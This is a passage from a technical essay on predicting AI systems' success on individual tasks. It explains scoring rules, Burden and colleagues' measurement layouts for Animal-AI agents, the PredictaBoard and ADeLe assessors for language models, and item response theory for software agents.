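| Five hard | 3 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The contributions total about 1.35, and dividing by ten gives 0.135. The skill score divides the sum of the same improvements, 0.30, by the constant forecast's total error, 2.40, which gives 0.125.

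Winkler's score has one theoretical advantage over the skill score. If *c* is fixed in advance, the forecaster's best strategy is always to state the true probability, even on a single task. The drawback of Winkler's score is that β becomes very small for above-average forecasts when the system nearly always succeeds. Suppose another agent solves all five easy tasks and four of five hard ones, a success rate of 90%, and its predictor forecasts 0.95 for each easy task and 0.7 for each hard one. The predictor's Brier score is 0.086, against 0.09 for the constant forecast, so its skill score is only 0.04. Its Winkler score is 0.375. This predictor is therefore worse than the first agent's by the skill score but much better by Winkler's.

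The high value comes entirely from the easy tasks, where a β of 0.01 multiplies every improvement and every loss by 100. If the agent had failed one of those five tasks, with *c* still at 0.9, Winkler's score would have dropped from 0.375 to −0.625, while the skill score would have dropped from 0.04 to −0.04.

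## How does a measurement layout turn task features into a probability?

The capability model in the ten-task example forecast 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.3 for hard ones. A measurement layout, the method that Burden and colleagues proposed, produces such forecasts through a chain of small formulas. Each formula compares one demand of the task, such as the distance to a reward, with one ability of the system. A final formula combines the results into a probability of success.

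### Known features, unknown profile

The researchers can list the task features, such as how large each reward is and how far away, but they don't know the system's profile, which consists of abilities, biases and a noise level. An ability is how much of a demand the system can handle. A bias is a preference that helps on some instances and hurts on others, such as a habit of turning right. The noise level covers whatever the listed features don't explain.

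Burden and colleagues call the formulas that join these inputs linking functions. Together they form a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities that point to it. Researchers observe the final success or failure but not the intermediate quantities, such as how well the agent navigates on a particular instance.

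All the unknowns in a measurement layout belong to one system, so researchers can fit the layout to that system's results alone. Item response theory, a standard method in psychological testing, also treats the difficulty of each task as unknown and needs results from many test-takers to estimate it. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which applies layouts to cooperation between AI agents, draws the same contrast. Burden and colleagues see fitting to one system as a practical advantage, because abilities measured relative to a population can change whenever someone adds a system to it, and new AI systems appear all the time. However, the system being measured has to attempt many varied instances.

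### The formulas for the Animal-AI agents

For the Animal-AI Olympics, Burden and colleagues chose 69 instances in which the agent only has to find a reward and reach it. They described each instance by four features:

- *distance* to the reward, from 0 to 5.3;
- *smallness* of the reward, from 0 for the largest to 1.9 for the smallest;
- *behind*, which is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it starts to one side and 1 if it starts behind;
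- *side*, which is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right.

The profile has a navigation ability, a visual ability, a left-right bias and a noise level. Three formulas produce the forecast:

navigation performance = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

visual performance = σ(visual ability − smallness)

p = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × ν

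The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2. Performance is therefore 0.5 when ability equals demand, and it rises smoothly as ability exceeds demand and falls smoothly as demand exceeds ability. Ability is measured in the same units as demand, so an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres should nearly always reach rewards well within that distance and rarely reach those well beyond it.

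In the navigation formula, a reward behind the agent counts as one and a half times its distance. The bias adds to the agent's ability on one side and subtracts from it on the other. An entrant called Thursday had an estimated navigation ability of 0.71 and a bias of 1.14 towards the right. For a reward one unit away, Thursday's navigation performance is σ(0.71 − 1.25 + 1.14) = 0.65 on the right and σ(0.71 − 1.25 − 1.14) = 0.16 on the left. The bias estimate has a standard deviation of 0.76, so the true gap between the two sides could be much smaller.

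The last formula is a weighted average of the probability predicted from the abilities and a constant, ν. Burden and colleagues define ν as one minus the agent's average success rate, though one would expect it to be the success rate itself. Their results are consistent with this definition. They simulated an agent that passed every instance with probability 0.1, and the fitted noise level was 0.11. With ν = 0.9 and abilities too low to contribute, the forecast is 0.11 × 0.9 ≈ 0.10, which matches the agent's success rate. If ν had been 0.1, the fitted noise level would probably have been near 1.

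### From results to a profile

Fitting a layout means working backwards from the results to the profile. Any candidate profile gives a probability of success for every instance, and therefore a probability of the whole record of successes and failures. Bayes' rule multiplies this by how plausible the profile was beforehand:

P(profile | results) ∝ P(profile) × Π pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

Each factor in the product is *pᵢ* if the agent succeeded on instance *i* and 1 − *pᵢ* if it failed.

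To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there is no noise or bias and only two profiles are possible, both equally likely at first. The agent is either a good navigator with poor sight (navigation 5, vision 0.3) or a poor navigator with good sight (navigation 2, vision 1.7). It fails to get a tiny reward four units in front of it. The good navigator had a 0.88 chance of failing and the poor one 0.95, so the probability that the agent is the good navigator only drops from 50% to 48%. Next, the agent reaches a reward of the largest size at the same distance. The good navigator had a 0.42 chance of doing this and the poor one only 0.10, so the probability that the agent is the good navigator rises to 79%. The first failure was therefore probably a failure of sight. Neither result could have shown this alone, because the first instance was difficult in both ways and the second gives little evidence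 about sight.

In the real layout, abilities can take any value in their range, so there are infinitely many candidate profiles. Burden and colleagues first treat every value of an ability or of the noise level as equally likely, and give the bias a bell curve centred on zero. They then use PyMC, a programming library for Bayesian models, to draw 2,000 profiles at random, with more plausible profiles drawn more often. These draws approximate the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each profile is given both the prior assumptions and the results.

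Sixty-nine results can leave that distribution wide. The agent Juohmaru, which succeeded on 54% of the instances, had these estimates:

| | Before any results: mean ± standard deviation | After 69 results |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation ability | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 2.50 ± 1.08 |
| Visual ability | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| Noise level | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |

The first column follows from the flat starting assumptions. The two ability estimates hardly moved from the middle of their ranges and are only somewhat more certain than before. Burden and colleagues describe Juohmaru as an agent that behaves as the features predict, failing more as rewards get smaller and more distant, so even a record that fits the features is evidently not enough to estimate two abilities precisely. They suggest concentrating the tests on instances near the limit of what the agent can do, since very easy and very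 hard ones provide little information.

The tests also have to vary the demands separately. If every distant reward were also tiny, we couldn't tell bad navigation from bad sight, however many results we had. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies measurement layouts, kept 16 capabilities after a screening for reliability. It grouped those into broader capabilities when their demands tended to appear in the same test items.

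### From a profile to a forecast

Forecasting uses the same formulas in the other direction. The table shows two forecasts for Juohmaru, calculated from its mean estimates. Both rewards are centred, so the bias has no effect, and ν is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

| | Near, large reward in front | Distant, small reward behind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 4 |
| Distance after adjusting for position | 1 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 |
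| Smallness | 0 | 1.9 |
| Navigation performance | σ(2.50 − 1) = 0.818 | σ(2.50 − 6) = 0.029 |
| Visual performance | σ(0.92 − 0) = 0.715 | σ(0.92 − 1.9) = 0.273 |
| Product of the two | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| Forecast | 0.74 × 0.585 + 0.26 × 0.46 = **0.55** | 0.74 × 0.008 + 0.26 × 0.46 = **0.13** |

The aggregate prediction would be 0.54 for both instances. The layout's prediction is similar for the easy instance but much lower, at 0.13, for the hard one. Nearly all of that 0.13 comes from the noise term, which contributes 0.12 to every forecast for this agent, however hard the task.

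The actual method puts each sampled profile through the formulas and averages the resulting probabilities, rather than using the mean abilities. The two calculations can give different results because the logistic function is curved. Replacing each of Juohmaru's abilities with two equally likely values, one standard deviation above and below the mean, gives a rough idea of the difference. The forecast for the near reward drops from 0.55 to 0.52, while the forecast for the distant one stays at 0.13. The full calculation would also account for any tendency for sampled profiles with high navigation values to have low visual ones. If the layout and its starting assumptions are right, the average across profiles is the probability of success given everything known about the agent, so it has the lowest expected Brier score of any forecast.

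### Multiplying and adding abilities

The Animal-AI layout multiplies navigation performance by visual performance because being good at one doesn't make up for being bad at the other. Navigating well doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. If one performance is 0.9 and the other 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the weaker ability limits the result.

Other tasks allow a choice of methods. A system might answer a factual question from memory or by looking it up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. Burden and colleagues recommend adding the weighted values in such cases. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.2 would give 0.55. They also allow a generalised mean, a formula with an exponent that can be adjusted to put the result anywhere between the smaller value and the larger one.

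| Way of combining 0.9 and 0.2 | Result | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.18 | the task needs both, and each can fail separately |
| Minimum | 0.20 | only the weaker ability matters |
| Average | 0.55 | one partly makes up for the other |
| Maximum | 0.90 | the better ability is enough |

These forecasts range from 0.18 to 0.90 for the same two abilities, so choosing the wrong rule for combining demands can make a forecast very inaccurate. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* calls this the central modelling choice. Designers choose a rule based on their knowledge of the task, but they can use held-out instances to test which of several rules predicts best.

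The product also shrinks as a layout includes more necessary abilities. Two performances of 0.95 multiply to about 0.90, and seven multiply to about 0.70. A layout with many abilities therefore gives low forecasts even for a capable system, unless each performance is very close to 1.

### A larger layout, for object permanence

Burden and colleagues' second layout multiplies seven performances together. It covers 2,188 instances from a test battery for object permanence. In these tests, an agent may have to remember where a reward went, choose among several hiding places, and cross ramps or avoid lava on the way. The profile has seven abilities, one left-right bias and one noise level.

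| Ability | What the task demands | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation on flat ground | distance to the reward | logistic, with the left-right bias added |
| Vision | smallness of the reward | logistic |
| Memory | seconds the reward is out of sight, up to 4 | logistic |
| Object permanence | 4 × the number of possible hiding places | logistic if something hides the reward, otherwise practically 1 |
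| Ramps, lava and platforms (three abilities) | whether the arena contains one | the ability itself if it does, otherwise 1 |

The 4 in the object-permanence row is the longest time a reward stays hidden. The paper's main text instead describes the demand as the number of hiding places times the actual time hidden, so the two versions differ for rewards that disappear only briefly.

The layout also assumes that object permanence depends on memory, because it multiplies the two performances. This assumption affects the fitted ability profile. When Burden and colleagues simulated an agent with sound object permanence but poor memory, the profile also showed slightly weak object permanence.

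The layout leaves out whether the reward is visible when the agent has to choose, and the red, green and blue values of the object hiding it. Transparent walls are on the list of task features but not in the printed formulas. The layout also has no feature for the type of task, which led to the mistaken profile of the agent that had object permanence only with cups.

These gaps arose because the researchers split into two teams. One team simulated 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other built the layout without knowing what those strengths and weaknesses were. The second team either overlooked the missing features or didn't think they would matter. But the first team had given one agent a 90% chance of failing whenever a strongly green object hid the reward, and the second team concluded that this agent had a slight problem with lava.

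The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimated object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 across the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. The error was also lower in this smaller group for most other abilities, though for vision it was higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.16. Features missing from the layout seem to have been a major source of error.

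Burden and colleagues advise designers to treat wide posterior distributions as a warning that the layout lacks an ability or a bias, or that there are too few instances. But a narrow distribution can still be wrong. One simulated agent had no object permanence and went wherever it had last seen the reward, which worked on 99% of the instances. The fitted model estimated its object permanence as nearly the highest possible, with little uncertainty. A layout can predict an agent's success well on familiar tasks while being wrong about the reason, and its forecasts would fail on new tasks where the agent's strategy no longer works.

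### A ceiling on the forecasts

The printed formulas also limit how much visual ability can change visual performance, which Burden and colleagues don't discuss. The logistic function has a fixed steepness because nothing multiplies the difference between ability and demand. In the Animal-AI layout, visual ability cannot exceed 1.9 and the smallness of a reward cannot fall below 0, so the highest possible visual performance is σ(1.9), or about 0.87. An agent with no visual ability still gets σ(0) = 0.5 for the same large reward.

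Navigation has a wider range and can reach σ(5.3) = 0.995, but the product of the two still can't exceed 0.87. This cap is too low for Trrrr, which succeeded on 99% of the instances. With Trrrr's published mean abilities, the forecast is only 0.84 even for a large reward right next to the agent. Juohmaru's forecasts also look too low. Its mean abilities allow at most 0.61 for a centred reward, yet it succeeded on 54% of all the instances, including hard ones.

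A fixed slope also makes the forecasts depend on the unit of measurement. If an agent has a navigation ability of 20 metres and the reward is 17 metres away, navigation performance is σ(3) = 0.95. In kilometres, the same agent and reward give σ(0.003), or almost exactly 0.5. The usual remedy is to multiply the difference by a slope estimated from the data. With a slope of 3, the highest visual performance would be σ(5.7), or 0.997. But the slope adds another unknown to a profile that is already hard to determine from 69 results.

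The actual ceiling may differ, because the fitted program could rescale the features before applying the logistic function. The printed object-permanence formulas do not match the results exactly. For example, they limit memory ability to 4.4, but the published profiles include values of 4.8. Burden and colleagues promised to release their code on publication, and anyone reusing the layout should check it for rescaling.

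Some evidence suggests that a ceiling also affected the object-permanence results. One simulated agent passed every instance, but the layout's Brier score of 0.022 for that agent implies that its forecasts were typically about 0.15 too low. Burden and colleagues attribute this to the starting assumptions, because Bayes' rule never quite reduces the probability of failure to zero. But with about 1,750 instances for fitting, those assumptions should have had little influence, and the fitted memory and vision abilities were already close to their limits. The fixed slope is a more likely cause, because even a memory ability of 4.8 gives a memory performance of only σ(0.8), or 0.69, when the reward is hidden for four seconds.

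## Do success predictors beat the average for language models?

To build a measurement layout, people must list what each task demands. They can do that for an arena with one reward, but a language-model benchmark may contain more than 10,000 questions on subjects from contract law to cell biology. Some researchers therefore skip the demands and fit a statistical model to patterns in the questions' text. Others have a language model rate each question's demands.

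Predictors based on rated demands and predictors based on patterns in the text both have to beat the language model's average success rate. Only a direct comparison of the two can show whether rated demands predict better.

### Patterns in the text

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard, their benchmark for assessors, from the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam questions, many with ten answer options. They divided the questions at random into fixed sets for training, validation and testing. They also had results for 38 of the models (all but three versions of GPT-4o) on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions. No assessor was trained on the BIG-Bench Hard questions, so they are used to test assessors under distribution shift.

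Pacchiardi and colleagues tried four embeddings (ways of turning a question into a list of numbers), from simple word counts to a commercial model from OpenAI. They converted the numbers into a probability of success with three methods, which were two versions of logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Applying these 12 combinations to 41 language models gives 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor.

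On the MMLU-Pro test questions, most of these pairs did slightly better or slightly worse than a forecast with no information about the question. Only a few did noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15. The Winkler score rescales the Brier score so that a constant forecast at the model's own average gets 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues show how the scores are distributed but don't report the raw Brier scores or how many pairs beat the average. For a language model with 75% accuracy, the constant forecast has a Brier score of about 0.19. If the skill score were also 0.15, the assessor would have lowered that to about 0.16, roughly what the best pairs achieved.

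None of the four embeddings was consistently better than the others. XGBoost did worse than logistic regression on Winkler's score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration.

The language model's own accuracy mattered more than the choice of method. For the weak models, no assessor got above 0 on Winkler's score. The richer embeddings did worse than the word counts for these models, but better for the strong ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the assessors for weak models had memorised chance patterns in the training set, and that these models are intrinsically hard to predict. I think guessing may explain much of this. A model that guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time on every subject, so an assessor has no differences between questions to find.

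Both scores were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, and calibration worsened most. Whether the assessors lost to the average is hard to tell, because a forecast scores zero on Winkler's score if it always gives the success rate on the test questions, which nobody knows in advance. In practice, a forecaster would use the average from MMLU-Pro. An assessor can beat that average but lose to the one from BIG-Bench Hard, much as the capability model did on the hard tasks in the earlier example. Pacchiardi and colleagues call carrying over the old accuracy "useless", but don't report how it scored.

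All the baseline assessors use unstructured features, so these results say nothing about whether interpretable demands would have done better.

### Accepting only the promising questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues rank the pairs mainly by a different measure, which is closer to how someone might use an assessor. The user sets a threshold, passes questions with a higher forecast to the language model and rejects the rest. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the accepted questions against the share rejected, for every possible threshold. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

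| Forecast | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy on this row and those above | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.85 | 30 | 26 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 86% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 30 | 12 | 72% | 100% |

A user who tolerates 20% errors can accept the first three rows, or 70% of the questions. This share, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call the predictably valid region, falls to 50% at a tolerance of 10% and to 20% at 5%. The aggregate prediction gives every question the same 0.72 chance of success, so the user must accept all of them or none. Since 28% of the answers are wrong, the user accepts none at any of the three tolerances.

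The share accepted depends only on the order of the forecasts, as AUROC does. If the four forecasts were 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares would be the same, but the Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.31, well above the 0.20 for the constant forecast. The definition also uses the best threshold in hindsight. A real user has to choose one beforehand, which requires roughly accurate probabilities.

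The measure also depends heavily on the language model's accuracy. A model with 96% accuracy needs no assessor to meet a 5% tolerance. The best model on MMLU-Pro had an accuracy of 75%, so even a perfect assessor, which rejects only questions that the model would get wrong, could accept at most 94% of the questions at a tolerance of 20%, 83% at 10% and 79% at 5%. The actual assessors did reasonably well at 20%, which isn't difficult when the model is already 75% accurate. The share of questions accepted fell sharply at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. On BIG-Bench Hard the shares were lower still, and different pairs did best.

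The highest-ranked pair at the 20% tolerance was a version of GPT-4o and an assessor that used logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings. Pacchiardi and colleagues printed the five questions GPT-4o failed on which this assessor was most confident of success. The forecasts were between 0.94 and 0.97, so each failure added at least 0.88 to the total squared error. The questions look easy, and Pacchiardi and colleagues blame the language model rather than the assessor.

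But at least two of the five questions have more than one right answer. One asks which expression equals 3 × (4 × 7), and the options include 21 × 4, 4 × 21 and 7 × 12, which all equal 84. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists "Procaryotic and Eucaryotic" and "Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic" as separate options. GPT-4o may well have picked a correct answer that the answer key did not accept. Five questions are far too few to estimate how common this is, but mistakes in the key limit how low any predictor's Brier score can go.

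### Predicting a new model from 100 answers

These assessors need thousands of results from the language model whose success they predict. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce this number to about a hundred by also using results from older models.

They first choose about 100 reference questions that all the older models have answered. They train a single "generic" assessor on every combination of an older model and a training question. The assessor's inputs are the model's successes and failures on the reference questions, plus either the training question's embedding or a measure of its similarity to each reference question. To predict a new model's success, they run that model on the reference questions only and give the results to the assessor. For example, if the new model fails the reference questions about cause and effect,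 the assessor can lower its forecasts for similar questions.

The test used two collections of questions. KindsOfReasoning has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets, with results from 14 OpenAI models. The assessor was trained on results from the older models and predicted the success of four versions of GPT-4. The second collection, a subset of HELM-Lite, has 4,285 questions and results from 30 models. Its new models were eight from the Claude and Llama families. Both choices of new models make the test hard, because these models differ a lot from those in the training data.

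When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than one trained on the new model's own results. On KindsOfReasoning, the generic assessor needed 100 results from the new model, while the other needed 26,270. The generic assessor also matched or beat two simpler alternatives in nearly every case, one that used only the 100 new results and one that treated all the older models as a single model. Choosing the reference questions with elaborate statistical methods was no better than choosing them at random.

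Predictions generally got worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues withheld whole kinds of questions, such as all the arithmetic. On some splits, even the assessor with thousands of results from the new model did poorly. No method was consistently best, and the simpler alternatives beat the generic assessor on several splits. With arithmetic withheld, one variant had an AUROC below 0.4, so it tended to rank failures above successes. OpenAI's embeddings, the best on familiar questions, often did worse than older and simpler ones.

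The study reports only AUROC. On familiar questions, the assessors ranked successes above failures better than a constant forecast can, but AUROC doesn't show whether their Brier scores were also better.

The average is also harder to beat here than it may seem, because 100 answers are enough to estimate it well. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the error in an average from 100 random questions adds only 0.24/100 = 0.0024 to the expected Brier score. Anyone who has run the new model on a random reference set can make this forecast without further testing.

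Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the predictions got so much worse on new kinds of questions because language models may be inherently unpredictable, though they also say that the embeddings may have missed the relevant patterns. To distinguish these explanations, one has to keep the language models and the questions the same and change only the features.

### Rating what a question demands

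*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared success predictors with average success rates for language models. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is low if the question resembles material the model probably saw in training, and volume, which is high if the question involves a lot of work. Ten easy sums that count as correct only if all ten answers are right have a high volume but require no more mathematical ability than one sum.

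Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or above. A classic test of whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief might get a 4 for social understanding and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each level roughly corresponds to the number of people needed for a 95% chance that at least one gets the answer right. That number is 1,000 for level 3 and 10,000 for level 4, according to the supplement to the version published in *Nature* by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026).

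GPT-4o used written rubrics that define the levels to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question also has a score from 0 to 100 for how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

Zhou and colleagues use the same ratings to build an ability profile for each language model. For logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they take the questions rated 3 for logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other scale. They calculate the model's success rate on these questions, repeat this for each level, and fit a falling curve to the results. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model gets only about half of such level-4 questions right.

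The profile resembles that of a measurement layout, except that Zhou and colleagues estimate each ability separately, while a layout estimates all of them together. They make the forecasts with a random forest instead of the profile, training a separate forest for each language model. The forest takes the 19 numbers for a question and returns a probability of success. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and can learn any pattern in the numbers.

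This predictor is therefore a hybrid, since it uses the demands that a capability model would use but has no explicit abilities and no formula that compares them with the demands. Zhou and colleagues mention that one could predict success by comparing the profile with the demands directly, but they consider a trained assessor better. Their main results thus show how useful the demands are as features, but not whether a structure like that of a measurement layout would make the forecasts better or worse.

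### Demands against embeddings and a fine-tuned model

Zhou and colleagues compared the demand-based assessor with two others. The first is also a random forest, but its input is the average of the question's word vectors from GloVe, an older method that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers. The second is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model whose success it predicts, while training the demand-based forest took four seconds on a laptop once the ratings existed.

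The 15 language models range from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. The table shows averages over all 15, weighted toward the more accurate models. ECE (expected calibration error) is the average gap between forecasts and success rates. The numbers are from the 2025 preprint.

| Test questions | Demands: AUROC | Demands: ECE | GloVe: AUROC | GloVe: ECE | Fine-tuned LLaMA: AUROC | Fine-tuned LLaMA: ECE |
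|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.480 | 0.114 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demands were no better at ranking than the fine-tuned model, which had a slightly higher AUROC for 10 of the 15 language models. The demands had the lower calibration error for all 15. The 2026 supplement also describes their calibration as nearly perfect and the other two assessors' as noticeably worse. This advantage may matter little on familiar tasks, because anyone with thousands of results could recalibrate the fine-tuned model.

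The case for predicting success from a question's demands is much stronger on unfamiliar questions, where nobody has results to recalibrate with. On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor had a higher AUROC and a lower calibration error than the fine-tuned model for all 15 language models. But it did worse than on familiar benchmarks, especially when predicting the success of reasoning models. For o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think that the training benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions to show where the best models start to fail.

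These results partly answer the question left open by the 100-instances study, because the language models and questions are the same within each row of the table. Unlike the demand-based forecasts, the GloVe forecasts were useless on new benchmarks, so at least some of the unpredictability came from the features rather than the language models.

The AUROC of 0.480 may make GloVe look worse than it was, however. GloVe's AUROC was below 0.5 for 7 of the 15 language models, and withholding benchmarks and then pooling the results can cause this by itself. Suppose a model gets 90% on one benchmark and 50% on another. The average from the remaining data is 50% when the first is withheld and 90% when the second is. The harder benchmark gets the higher forecast, so even the plain average would rank the pooled questions backwards.

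### Estimating the missing Brier scores

Zhou and colleagues dismiss average accuracy as a rival because it has an AUROC of 0.5 and is calibrated only on familiar questions. Both points are correct, but the paper's main results contain no Brier scores, so they don't show how much better the demands predict success. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, a summary of the preprint, says the system predicted the success of models like GPT-4o with "approximately 88% accuracy". This number looks like the AUROC, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the largest LLaMA model, rather than the share of correct yes-or-no predictions.

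For familiar tasks, the Brier scores can be estimated from the calibration plots in the 2026 supplement, which give the number of questions in each tenth of the forecast range. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a fraction *p* of the questions with forecast *p* are successes, and their average squared error is p(1 − p). The estimates below average this error over all the questions, using the midpoint of each tenth as the forecast. The constant forecast is each model's own success rate.

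| Language model | Success rate | Brier score, constant forecast | Estimated Brier score, demands | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Calibration errors of the reported size could move these Brier scores by about 0.01 in either direction, but the demand-based assessor would still beat the average for all four models, by a wide margin for GPT-4o. By the same method, about 83% of its yes-or-no predictions for GPT-4o would be correct, compared with 71% for always predicting success.

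This is a much bigger gain than almost any assessor achieved on MMLU-Pro, but I wouldn't attribute all of it to the demands. On these 20 benchmarks, even a random forest on GloVe vectors had an average AUROC of 0.805, while the best assessors in PredictaBoard, some of which used far better embeddings, had about 0.7. A likely reason is that the ADeLe questions are more varied. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a predictor can do well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. If a model gets 90% on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size, a forecast of 0.9 for every question in the first and 0.5 for every question in the second has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it doesn't distinguish between questions in the same benchmark.

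A model's average success rate on each benchmark would therefore be a better reference on familiar tasks than its overall average, but Zhou and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include it. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't say how much of the estimated skill of 0.38 for GPT-4o comes from information about individual questions.

### What AUROC implies on new benchmarks

A new benchmark has no average of its own yet, so beating the overall average means more there. We can't tell from AUROC alone whether the demands beat the overall average, but we nearly can from AUROC and calibration error together, because a high AUROC guarantees some resolution.

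To see why, recalibrate the forecasts, so that each equals the success rate of its group, and draw two questions at random with forecasts *r₁* and *r₂*, where *r₁* is the higher one. The probability that only the first is a success is r₁(1 − r₂), and the probability that only the second is a success is r₂(1 − r₁). The difference between these is r₁ − r₂. AUROC counts the first case as a correct ranking and the second as an incorrect one. Averaged over all pairs, the surplus of correct rankings therefore equals the average gap *G* between two forecasts. A fraction 2s(1 − s) of all pairs contain one success and one failure, where *s* is the overall success rate, and among those the surplus is 2 × AUROC − 1. So

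G = 2s(1 − s)(2 × AUROC − 1)

Resolution is the variance of the recalibrated forecasts, which equals half the average squared gap. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so if the average gap is *G*, resolution is at least G²/2. If recalibration changes the order of the forecasts, it can only raise the AUROC, so the bound still holds. On the ten held-out tasks from the earlier example, *s* was 0.6 and the AUROC was 0.71, so *G* was 0.2. The bound was therefore 0.02, and the actual resolution was 0.04.

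For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, the success rate of 0.713 and the AUROC of 0.826 imply a resolution of at least 0.036. The demand-based assessor beats the average if its calibration term is smaller than that. This term can't exceed the expected calibration error, which was 0.058, multiplied by the largest gap between the forecast and actual success rates in any group. It could reach 0.036 only if the forecasts for some group were off by more than 60 percentage points, which is unlikely when the average gap is about 6 points.

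The same calculation gives a higher number for five of the other language models and a lower one for nine, but for 14 of the 15 models, some group would have to be off by at least 20 points to cancel the gain. The bound on resolution is also quite conservative, so the demand-based assessor very probably had a better Brier score on new benchmarks than the average success rate did for nearly all of them. The exception is Babbage-002, which succeeded so rarely that an error of about 10 points could have cancelled the gain, so the comparison is inconclusive for that model. This argument is weaker evidence than a published Brier score would be, because it relies on calibration errors measured in bins, which can hide errors within a bin.

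The reference is also hard to beat, because it is the constant forecast that scores best in hindsight. The average from earlier benchmarks would have scored worse.

### Are interpretable demands really better features?

The result on new benchmarks is the best evidence that demands predict better than unstructured features, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. GPT-4o processed every question to rate its demands, while the other two assessors used averaged GloVe vectors or a much smaller language model. Some of the advantage could therefore come from GPT-4o extracting more information from the questions rather than from the scales. One could test this by giving GPT-4o's embeddings to a random forest, or by having the small model do the rating. The 2026 supplement has a section on other raters, including the model used as the fine-tuned baseline, which could offer a closer comparison.

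The 19 features also include some that have little to do with ability. A predictor can learn from the guessing scale alone that multiple-choice questions are easier, and from the atypicality scale that models do better on questions they may have memorised. Zhou and colleagues say that guessing and memorisation seem to have quite a large effect on predictability. This matters for the claim that the forecasts work because they match a task's cognitive demands with a model's abilities, though not for someone who only wants good forecasts.

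The scales may also be more detailed than forecasting requires. Zhou and colleagues found that 11 broader dimensions, or just the six most informative ones, predicted almost as well as all 19. Someone adapting the method to new questions could probably start with a handful of ratings per question, then check whether adding the others improves the Brier score on held-out questions.

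## Do task-level models predict the success of software agents?

A software agent is a language model inside a program, called the scaffold, that lets it run commands, edit files and try again when something fails. In a typical task, the agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug, and automated tests check whether its fix works. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, costs about $350 to $500. A good forecast of the agent's success can therefore save money.

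Forecasts that use information about the task generally rank agents' successes and failures better than average success rates do. There are far fewer Brier scores than ranking results, and the clearest ones are for a single agent.

### Ability minus difficulty

Unlike a measurement layout, item response theory learns how hard each task is from the results of many test-takers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each agent has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, *b*. The probability of success is

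p = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the logistic function, as in a measurement layout, so an agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

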